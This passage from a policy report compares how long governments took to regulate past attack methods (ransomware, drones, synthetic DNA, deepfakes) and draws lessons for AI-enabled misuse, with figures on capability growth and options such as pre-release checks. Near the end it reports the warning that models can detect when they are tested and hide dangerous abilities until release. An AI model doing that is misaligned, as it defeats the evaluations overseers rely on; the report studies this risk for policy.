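| Ransomware | May 1996 | Sep 2013 | Sep 2008 | May 2021 (pipelines) | May 2021 | 25.1 | 7.7 | Under 0.1 |
| 3D-printed guns | May 2013 | Oct 2019 | May 2013 | Jan 2020 (design files) | May 2021 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Synthetic DNA | Jul 2002 | — | Nov 2009 | Apr 2024 (research grants) | — | 21.8 | — | — |
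| Poisoned medicine | Sep 1982 | Sep 1982 | Oct 1982 | Nov 1982 | Feb 1983 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hijacking | May 1961 | May 1961 | Sep 1961 | Dec 1972 | Jan 1973 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.1 |
| Liquid bombs | Dec 1994 | Dec 1994 | 1995 | Aug 2006 | Aug 2006 | 11.7 | 11.7 | Under 0.1 |
| Shoe bombs | Dec 2001 | — | Dec 2001 | Aug 2006 | Aug 2006 | 4.6 | — | Under 0.1 |
| Gene splicing | Nov 1973 | — | 1974 | Jun 1976 | Jun 1976 | 2.6 | — | Under 0.1 |
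| Blinding lasers | Early 1995 | — | Sep 1995 | Oct 1995 | Jul 1998 | 0.6 | — | 2.8 |
| Quantum code-breaking | — | — | Dec 2016 | Jun 2026 | Due end of 2030 | — (31.6 from Shor's method) | — | 4.5 if on schedule |
| Sexual deepfakes | Dec 2017 | Dec 2017 | Mar 2019 | May 2025 | May 2026 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| Cloned voices | Nov 2016 | Mar 2019 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2024 | Feb 2024 | 7.3 | 4.9 | None |
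| AI-run intrusions | Feb 2024 | Sep 2025 | Jun 2026 | Jun 2026 (lifted after 18 days) | Jun 2026 | 2.3 | 0.7 | None |

The thirteen defined demonstration lags range from about a month to 25.1 years, with a median of 6.7 years. The nine harm lags range from about a month to 11.7 years, with a median of 4.9 years. These medians don't estimate how long governments usually take, because the sample is small and hand-picked, includes four cases chosen because they were known to be slow, and leaves out methods that never led to a rule. Those four cases are also fairly recent, so we can't use the table to test the pacing problem's claim that law is falling further behind.

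The lag for an individual method depends heavily on the start date. The laser treaty looks almost immediate when counted from the arms fairs of 1995, but it took about nine years from the first call for a ban. The ransomware lag drops from 25.1 years to 7.7 if the count begins with CryptoLocker. The median rises only from 6.7 years to about 7.5 when every method is counted from the earliest start date in the case histories, because several of the lags are close to seven years.

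The lag for drones could also be measured from two other dates. *Drones in Iraq and Syria* (2016), from the Center for the Study of the Drone, reports that DJI unveiled its first Phantom, the quadcopter that helped make drones popular, on January 7, 2013, and that an August 2014 video first showed the Islamic State flying one. Measuring from these dates gives demonstration lags of 5.7 and about 4.1 years. But the first date is only a product launch, and the video shows the group using a drone without showing an attack.

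The drone harm date is also debatable. Al Arabiya's *ISIS drone kills Kurdish fighters hurts French troops* (2016) describes the aircraft that killed two Kurdish fighters that October as a small plane with a styrofoam body. Most people would not call that a consumer drone. In January 2017 the Islamic State released a video of nearly a dozen bomb drops from modified quadcopters, and such drones later killed people, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Counting only quadcopters would cut the harm lag from 2.0 years to 1.7 or less.

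Choosing a different rule for the table has a larger effect than changing the harm date by a few months. If the table used the counter-drone powers of local police instead of those of federal agencies, and the general ransomware reporting law instead of the pipeline directive, the median harm lag would rise from 4.9 to 7.4 years.

Seven of the fourteen rules took less than six weeks from the event that prompted them. They covered medicine packaging, passenger screening, liquids, shoes, pipelines, cloned voices and the two AI models. Yet their median demonstration lag is 7.3 years, compared with 6.7 for the other seven if quantum code-breaking is counted from 1994. The agencies drafted these rules quickly after the event, but in most cases they had gone years before it without drafting anything.

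### Disasters that focus attention

A focusing event, which is a sudden and visible harm, is the obvious candidate for what prompts a slow government to act. The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave this idea its first full test in *After Disaster* (1997), which studied the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that heavier damage and more news coverage generally brought more attention to the problem a disaster had exposed. The effect of that attention varied. As Birkland recounts, the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil pollution law, while the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had weaker results. In the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, he attributes much of the variation to the internal politics of each field.

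None of Birkland's four kinds of disaster was a deliberate attack. The public may blame the company and the regulator for an oil spill, but after an attack there is also an attacker to blame, and a government can promise to catch him without changing any rules.

The explanation fits Colonial Pipeline well, since binding rules followed 20 days after the attack, but not WannaCry, a worldwide outbreak that led to very little binding law. Studying only disasters that led to laws would miss cases like WannaCry, so a fair test has to choose the events first and then check which ones led to laws.

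*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) compared what American state legislatures did after mass shootings with what they did otherwise. It used more than 20,000 gun bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws from 1990 to 2014, according to The Conversation's *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting*. A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in the state by 15% over the following year, and the rise was larger when there was more news coverage. But the researchers found no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened gun restrictions. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening restrictions doubled.

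American gun politics is unusually polarized, so the result may not apply to rules on painkillers or pipelines. It does show that a disaster can reliably lead to new bills but not always to new rules, and that those rules can be either stricter or looser than before.

### Three streams and a window

John Kingdon, another political scientist, offered an explanation for this gap in 1984. He argued that policy changes markedly only when three largely separate processes, which he called streams, come together:

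- **Problems:** an issue gets the attention of policymakers, who can attend to only a few at a time.
- **Policies:** specialists have a workable solution ready, usually after years of revising it and getting others used to it.
- **Politics:** the people in power have a motive and an opportunity to adopt that solution.

The streams meet during a brief "window of opportunity". Because attention can shift overnight but a solution takes years to develop, advocates prepare proposals in advance and wait for a problem to attach them to. Kingdon compared these advocates to surfers waiting for a big wave.

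Kingdon's evidence came mainly from more than 240 interviews with people involved in US health and transport policy. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, note that others have since applied his ideas to nearly every kind of policy and country, but mostly superficially. The approach appeals partly because a researcher can read one book and write up a case without testing a hypothesis. The lack of testing is a serious weakness here, because once a law has passed, someone can nearly always describe three streams that met just before it.

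The policy stream is the easiest part to check, because it depends on whether a solution existed before the crisis. Tamper-resistant packaging had existed for decades before the Tylenol murders. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly worked out, technically viable and easy to implement, and a foil seal met all three criteria. After WannaCry, legislatures had no comparable fix for ransomware that they could simply require.

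Kingdon's account fits synthetic DNA less well. Mehta and Hopkins use the account to explain why federal actions on DNA screening rose from three between 2006 and 2018 to eighteen between 2022 and early 2026. But as with the states after a mass shooting, most of this activity did not produce binding rules. The eighteen actions include letters, strategies, reports and bills. Only the 2024 framework required anyone outside government to buy from suppliers that screen, and it lasted nine days.

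Cairney and Jones also discuss a rival account, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory, in which long periods of stability end in sudden large changes. Under this theory, a new idea can win quickly, without years of softening up, if it reaches a body less committed to the existing policy. The counter-drone law is the opposite case, since Congress spent years extending its own temporary policy.

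### Powers that officials already held

All seven rules made within six weeks came from agencies using powers they already had, so none had to wait for Congress. The cloned-voice ruling, for example, reinterpreted a 1991 law.

Having a power did not make an agency use it early. The pipeline regulator, for example, did not use its power over pipeline computers until the Colonial attack. This is the main reason the seven rules look fast when measured from one start date and slow when measured from another. An existing power shortens the time between a decision to act and a rule, but it seems to have little effect on when officials decide to act.

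The power to act in a day may even have a drawback, because knowing it can act that fast gives an agency less reason to act in advance. Its officials can reasonably tell themselves they are keeping the power in reserve. The files behind these cases don't show whether anyone reasoned this way, but the pipeline history is consistent with it.

### Chokepoints, conflicting laws and industry

Gene splicing best supports the idea that a chokepoint speeds up regulation, because it had few laboratories and one main American funder. Synthetic DNA is a counterexample, since a US advisory board identified the point where suppliers take orders as the place to intervene in 2006, but the first funding condition came more than 17 years later. The chokepoint may have slowed regulation, because a handful of large suppliers could organize their own screening and make the problem look handled.

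Chokepoints affect how well a rule works more than how soon a government adopts it. The federal rule on gun kits, for instance, reached sellers but not people printing frames at home.

Conflict with existing law explains much of the delay over drones. Criminal laws barred officers from bringing drones down, and Congress exempted them one group of agencies at a time. The new powers also came with conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, a local force that wants to bring drones down needs a signed plan for each operation, must notify the training centre in advance, and must tell air traffic regulators within five minutes of activating its equipment. It then has 48 hours to report what happened. These conditions answer reasonable objections about safety and abuse, but they also make the powers slower to put into use.

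Passenger screening doesn't fit this explanation. Searching every traveller without suspicion raised an obvious constitutional question in 1972, yet the government ordered the searches 25 days after a hijacking and left the question for the courts to settle later. A conflict of rights seems to delay a rule mainly when officials feel they can wait for it to be resolved.

Industry support helped with medicine packaging, where manufacturers proposed a national standard. Airlines' resistance helps explain why passenger screening took 11.6 years to introduce. But support alone is not enough, as the U.S. response to drones shows. At a Senate hearing, a senator said the industry had been asking for clear rules and counter-drone powers for local police "for several years now". Congress had meanwhile extended the temporary federal powers eight times.

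Drug companies wanted packaging rules because they were losing sales while buyers distrusted their bottles. Drone makers would also have liked clear rules, but they could sell drones without them.

By the 2020s synthetic DNA had most of the advantages on this list. The government could attach conditions to grants, a few firms dominated the market, the largest of them wanted a law, and there was no serious conflict of rights. There had been no disaster, but that doesn't seem decisive, since gene splicing and blinding lasers got rules within three years without one.

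In both the gene splicing and Tylenol cases, the lack of a rule hurt a powerful group. Biologists could not do the experiments they wanted until guidelines existed, and drug companies could not win back frightened customers. The laser treaty was under milder pressure, from a conference already scheduled for 1995. By contrast, DNA suppliers and their customers went on trading normally for two decades. This explanation covers more of the cases than any of the five alone, but it came from the same fourteen cases it explains, so it needs testing on others.

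### Deciding and carrying out

In nearly every row of the table, governments took longer to decide on a response than to carry it out. The exceptions are medicine packaging, where factories needed new machinery, and the laser treaty, which had to wait for enough states to join. If the count starts at the harm date, printed guns are a third exception, because a court blocked the new controls on design files for more than a year.

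Carrying out a rule is harder than the table suggests, because the first rule was often the narrowest. A few federal departments or about a hundred pipeline operators can adapt quickly, but implementation took longer when governments extended the same protections more widely. The ransomware reporting law has gone 4.7 years without a final rule, and Mascellino notes that for now only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to the US cybersecurity agency. Local police got their counter-drone powers a year ago, but hardly any forces have an officer qualified to bring a drone down.

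Remote ID, the electronic number plate for drones, shows how measuring to an official start date can leave out part of this delay. The 3.2-year implementation lag given earlier runs from the January 2021 rule to March 2024, when enforcement on pilots began. For the defence to work, the people meant to use the rule must also be able to do so. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, began examining whether they could in July 2022 and published its findings in June 2024.

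GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that state and local police groups knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. An officer could pick up a drone's ID number but had no quick way to identify its owner, because privacy law keeps the register of owners closed to the public and the aviation regulator had not finished a tool for authorized users. GAO spoke to only 23 police and industry groups and warned that they were not a representative sample, but the tool was unfinished regardless of what those groups knew.

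The regulator had that tool by January 2026 and demonstrated access to local officers at a conference in March. On that evidence, the implementation lag is at least 5.2 years, two years longer than the enforcement date implies. The Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, chose not to take part and so has no direct access to the data. The Department of Homeland Security planned to finish its own police app by August 2025, and GAO still lists its recommendation on the app as open.

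Delay in carrying out a law attracts less attention than delay in passing one. The public can easily see when there is no law, but once politicians have announced one, the problem appears solved. CISA, for example, has missed deadlines for the ransomware rule and has faced complaints but no penalty.

### The case for waiting

A long delay can be the right choice, because a public demonstration proves that an attack is possible but doesn't prove that anyone will want to use it. Ransomware was almost unused for 17 years after its weak point was fixed in 1996, and nobody is known to have attacked with ordered DNA. The Combating Terrorism Center recounts that terrorist groups experimented with drones long before one of their drones killed anyone. A government that wrote a rule for each demonstration would burden many people to prevent attacks that would never have come.

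No one knows how many demonstrated methods go unused. The table can't show this, because it includes only methods that attracted official attention. The Combating Terrorism Center complained that there was little empirical work even on terrorist drones, which newspapers had covered heavily for years. The claim that most demonstrated methods go unused is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of examples.

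The evidence that early rules can go wrong is firmer. The 2004 smallpox law arguably made criminals of companies serving vaccine laboratories. In 2012 Congress banned new rules for hobby aircraft, and six years later it had to undo the ban. How much harm such errors do depends on how easily someone can correct them. The limits on gene splicing loosened within three years as evidence came in, but the smallpox law remains law, and airline passengers had to take off their shoes for almost 19 years.

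Governments can also learn from waiting. When the aviation regulator proposed Remote ID on December 31, 2019, it wanted drones to send their identity over the internet, typically through mobile phone networks, as well as broadcast it nearby. After taking public comments, it left the internet requirement out of the final rule a year later and admitted it had not anticipated many of the difficulties. If it had issued the proposed rule immediately, the rule would probably have failed in practice.

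Officials learn little from waiting alone, except whether an attack has happened yet. The government learned about gene splicing from experiments, and about new encryption by publishing proposals and inviting people to break them in a contest. By contrast, the voluntary DNA guidance of 2010 stood unchanged for 13 years, and for much of that time nobody was running a comparable test of whether it worked.

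The people with the best information may also keep it to themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written to advise the state, cites oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented what they knew while governments were deciding whether to regulate them. It does not suggest that AI companies have behaved like tobacco companies. It argues that officials can base policy on historical comparisons, modelling and simulations without waiting for observed harm. However, simulations and historical comparisons are weaker evidence than a record of real attacks, and can overstate or understate the threat.

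The size of the possible loss matters more than any of this. Let *p* be the chance of an attack in a given year, *H* the harm it would do, *f* the share of attacks that a rule would prevent, and *c* the rule's yearly cost. Ignoring what might be learned by waiting, the rule is worth having if

*f* × *p* × *H* > *c*

Suppose a hypothetical rule costs $30 million a year and would prevent half of all attacks. If an attack would do $600 million of damage, the rule pays for itself once the yearly chance of an attack passes 10%. If the attack could start a pandemic costing $600 billion, the threshold falls to 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

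A record of years without an attack is useful evidence in the first case but nearly useless in the second. Even if the chance of an attack were 12% every year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of going 24 years without one. So 24 years without an attack make a yearly risk much above 12% unlikely, if the risk has stayed constant. They cannot distinguish a risk of 1% from a risk of 0.001%, and decisions about a pandemic depend on differences within that range. Waiting another decade would barely narrow the range.

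The argument for acting is stronger when the harm can't be reversed. A government can repeal a bad rule, even if slowly, and a company can restore its files from a backup, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread. The formula also leaves out that officials who wait for the first attack may not learn how likely it was until it happens.

These estimates have a weakness that helps the other side's case. If *H* is large enough, almost any rule passes the test, even one aimed at a threat that is only imagined. *f* then needs at least as much scrutiny as *H*, because a rule that stops no attacks is worth nothing, however terrible the attack would be. Sceptics of DNA screening make roughly this argument when they say a skilled attacker has other ways to get a pathogen.

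By this reasoning, waiting was easier to defend for ransomware before 2013 than it ever was for synthetic DNA. Ransomware later cost its victims billions of dollars, while ordered DNA has so far caused no losses. But most ransomware losses are limited and repairable, and no rule available in the 1990s would have prevented many of them. For DNA, a cheap rule was available by the end of 2006, and the potential loss had no obvious upper limit.

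## What the delays imply for AI-enabled misuse

AI is improving so quickly that attackers' capabilities could grow much more during a few years' delay than they did with drones or printed guns. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures this improvement by task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table divides some past delays by that doubling time.

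| Delay | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden calls to the ruling on cloned voices | 18 days | 0.16 | 12% |
| First Tylenol deaths to the packaging rule | 37 days | 0.34 | 26% |
| White House drone crash to the 2018 law | 44 months | 12.3 | About 5,000-fold |
| Median harm lag for nine attack methods | 4.9 years | 16.3 | About 80,000-fold |

In November, the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. A 5,000-fold increase would bring that to about 135,000 hours, or almost 70 years of full-time work. Nobody has measured a task that long, and it is hard to see how anyone could, so the calculation is more useful for comparing delays than for predicting what AI will do.

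The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months. At seven months, task length doubles 6.3 times during the delay after the White House crash, growing 80-fold instead of 5,000-fold.

### Why task length is a poor measure of harm

The tests cover a narrow range of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can check the answers. When METR tried the same method on work that involves looking at a screen and clicking, task lengths were 40 to 100 times shorter. Growing a virus also takes practical laboratory skill, which software tasks do not test.

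An attack that takes very little time can do a lot of damage. The magician who cloned Biden's voice needed less than 20 minutes, so the ability to complete longer tasks would have added nothing to that attack. How reliable the AI must be also depends on the attack. A gang that tries to extort a thousand companies can profit even if the AI usually fails, but someone with only one chance at a target needs a much higher success rate than the 50% METR usually reports.

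Tests of hacking ability come closer to measuring the danger. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 1 two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same help. Even so, models went from beating an easy network to beating the hardest one in less than eight months, which is less time than most of the laws in this report took to pass.

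### Whether the trend will last

The doubling time holds up well when the analysis uses more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), it moved by less than 10%, although the task length of any one model could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

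*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in task lengths would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. At the time, task lengths were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

A more serious doubt is whether the gains extend to ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google.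 At an 80% success rate, the chart implied task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam had to estimate some of METR's numbers from a different index, but only an enormous error in that step would close the gap.

Progress could also speed up, because AI now does some of the research that improves AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

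The fast trend is a reasonable guide to cyberattacks, since a program can usually check whether a break-in worked. It is a much weaker guide to fraud or biological weapons.

### The months before a capability spreads

A more useful number for governments is how long only a few groups have access to a dangerous capability. A developer may first give a new model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and later sell a version with safeguards. Eventually another developer releases an open-weight model of similar ability. Anyone can then download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and remove the safeguards, and no company can close an attacker's account.

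Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits a trend to METR's task lengths. Epoch AI and Britain's AISI tested only cyber abilities. Epoch AI's results appear in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

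| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall scores on December 3, 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro; 177 days for Amazon Ergo |
| Mozilla | Task length | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

For cyberattacks, the best current estimate of the gap is therefore four to seven months, and the gap seems to be shrinking. The British estimate starts from a closed model's release, so restricting a model before release gives defenders more time. If restricted models follow the same pattern, an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview was due between August and November 2026.

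The median harm lag of 4.9 years is more than eight times the top of that range. Of the rules governments made for earlier attack methods, only the one on medicine packaging clearly came within seven months of the first demonstration. But half of those rules came less than six weeks after the event that prompted them. If officials treated the appearance of a restricted model as such an event, an agency with existing powers could act before the capability spread.

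### How long American AI laws take

A legislature would probably act too late. The table shows how long five American AI laws took from introduction to enactment, and how many doublings would occur in that time at the November 2026 rate.

| Law | Introduced | Enacted | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems | April 2024 | May 2024 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| California transparency law for the largest developers (SB 53) | January 2025 | September 2025 | 8.7 | 2.4 |
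| New York safety law for the largest developers (RAISE Act) | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | June 2024 | May 2025 | 11.0 | 3.1 |
| Federal law on research into detecting deepfakes | November 2019 | December 2020 | 13.1 | 3.6 |

All five of these bills passed, so they make legislatures look faster than they are. California's governor vetoed an earlier and stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The state took almost 20 months from that bill's introduction to enact a law on catastrophic risks from AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took 11 months, although only two members of the House voted against it. Colorado passed its law quickly, but the legislature then postponed the start date.

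A larger survey, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), examined 684 federal bills, laws, orders and other documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Most of those that mentioned a given risk spent no more than a few sentences on it. The survey left out general laws that also apply to AI, so it does not show that the risks are unregulated.

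### A chokepoint that leaks

Only a few companies build the most capable models, which gives officials an advantage they did not have with drones. These companies can watch for misuse and close an attacker's account, as Anthropic did after the spying campaign of 2025. They can also add a safeguard for every customer at once.

Officials lose that control when a developer publishes a model's weights. The files then spread much as the Liberator's design did, although running the largest models requires far more expensive equipment than a home 3D printer. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. A US ban would not apply to Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are among the best.

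AI also differs from earlier technologies because one model can help with many kinds of attack. A DNA supplier looks for dangerous sequences, while an AI developer has to spot hacking, fraud, sexual deepfakes and work on pathogens among requests that are mostly lawful. One good safeguard can reduce several of these dangers at once, but a crude restriction also blocks legitimate users, including people defending their networks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds that the danger increasingly comes from the model combined with its tools and the software that runs it. If so, a rule that covers only models will miss part of the problem.

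### Checking models before release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a leading advocate of legally required checks. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September 2026 he called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could catch up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a federal law:

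- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A much stronger new model could not help build its successor for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- The government could slow development at the frontier, including by blocking risky training.

The best argument for checking models before release is that some releases cannot be undone. A company cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, though it can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Someone has to check each model because, in the British tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated failures gave little warning that its successors would succeed every time.

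Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow part of the plan. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026). At the November rate, 14 days is about an eighth of the doubling time, and the proposed legal wait is between half and four-fifths of it. The wait is meant to address AI that improves itself, so it would help against misuse only by giving defenders a little more time.

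*AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reported that other developers backed the September call, but that policymakers could not agree on how to respond. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November plan got a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules that hold back its competitors. The accusation has some force, because audits cost a large company proportionally less than a small one. That is a reason to exempt small developers, but it does not show that the checks would fail.

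The technical objections are stronger. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release. American checks would also not cover foreign developers. In July the British institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), but neither can stop a Chinese company from releasing a model. Amodei proposes negotiating with China on safety while keeping limits on chip exports. Parekh notes that Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year.

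### Triggers set in advance

A government or company can agree beforehand what action a given test result will lead to, instead of deciding what to do about each model. For example, if a model breaks into a set test network in half its attempts, the developer might have to restrict it to defenders for 90 days while officials warn hospitals and power companies.

Agreeing in advance on what will trigger action is meant to shorten the time governments spend deciding to act, which was usually the longest part of past delays. It lets them settle disagreements before they are under pressure. AI companies are the main users of this approach so far. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several companies also released models with extra safeguards that year, without waiting for an attack, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help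 novices make biological weapons.

Most of these frameworks are voluntary, so a company under commercial pressure can change its own threshold. A threshold set in law would prevent this, but it would be harder to correct if it were set at the wrong level.

The choice of test matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a law had set its trigger at a certain task length with 80% success. Naam's 33-fold gap between the METR-based estimates and OpenAI's internal data is about five doublings, so the trigger could come 18 months earlier on one measure than on the other. Tests also become outdated. In May 2026, METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and METR had to write harder ones. Someone therefore needs the authority to replace a trigger's test much faster than a legislature would.

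### Guidance and existing law

Many lawyers would rather rely on the courts and on soft law, such as standards and industry codes. Gary Marchant, the legal scholar who described the pacing problem, has argued for soft law in AI since at least 2019, because organizations can agree on it and revise it much faster than a legislature can pass or amend a law. The Trump administration's model-access arrangement is also formally voluntary.

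Existing law has the shortest lag because it applies from the first day, as Japan's gun law did to printed guns. Lawsuits can also reach conduct that nobody thought to regulate, without the risk of writing a bad rule in a hurry. Companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it even when no rule requires it.

But liability works only if victims can sue someone who can pay. They may never find the attacker, and a foreign developer of an open-weight model may be beyond the courts' reach. Even a rich company could not cover the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit deters too little where the possible harm is greatest. It is also unclear how far American courts will hold developers responsible for what criminals do with their models. Voluntary standards are limited too, because some companies will not follow them, as with DNA screening.

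### Strengthening the targets

Defences at the target work no matter who has the model, including a foreign army or a criminal with downloaded weights. A patched server resists both AI and human attackers. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defence. Booz Allen, a consultancy that would profit from the work, wants a "binding readiness clock" for critical infrastructure.

The autumn of 2026 has been an early test. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, nicknamed "Black October", as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. Lambert thinks more people and money are now going into patching the internet, and he takes reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that "the system" is working. That seems a little generous, since overworked teams may also miss things.

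Finding flaws is also quicker than fixing them, because many organizations are slow to install patches, as WannaCry showed. A small hospital may need years to replace old equipment, far longer than the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up. Some targets are very hard to strengthen. A software patch can't protect a person who hears a relative's faked voice begging for money, although banks can delay large transfers. Vaccines and better hospital ventilation would reduce the harm from an engineered virus, but they take years, and governments tend to cut such spending when there has been no outbreak.

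### The nearest precedents

Strengthening the targets most resembles the replacement of encryption, where new algorithms were ready before anyone urgently needed them. The comparison works well for widely used software, where a few maintainers can fix a flaw for millions of users, but not for the thousands of organizations that must install each fix themselves. Cryptographers also had decades of warning, whereas defenders against AI-enabled attacks have months.

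Checks on AI models before release resemble the gene-splicing guidelines of 1976. In both cases, a few expert organizations did the risky work and understood it better than officials. A law that barred the release of an advanced model until it passed a set test would give developers a reason to push for clear, workable tests, much as the pause on experiments did for biologists. But unlike American biologists then, AI companies do not depend on one main funder, and they compete with foreign laboratories that American rules don't cover. The guidelines were also meant to prevent accidents rather than attacks.

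The same guidelines are a partial precedent for triggers, since they required stronger containment for riskier experiments. However, a biologist could categorize an experiment from its plan, whereas a developer learns what a model can do only after training it. No earlier case had a rule that took effect automatically when a technology reached a measured level, so triggers are promising but untested. Voluntary guidance most resembles DNA screening, which worked reasonably well among the companies that joined.

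The precedents suggest different priorities for hacking and biological weapons. For hacking, defenders can fix much of the most widely used software in the time they have, so strengthening targets deserves the most money. For biological weapons, there is no quick fix, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Checking AI models before release is therefore more valuable for preventing biological attacks, even if it delays the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months.
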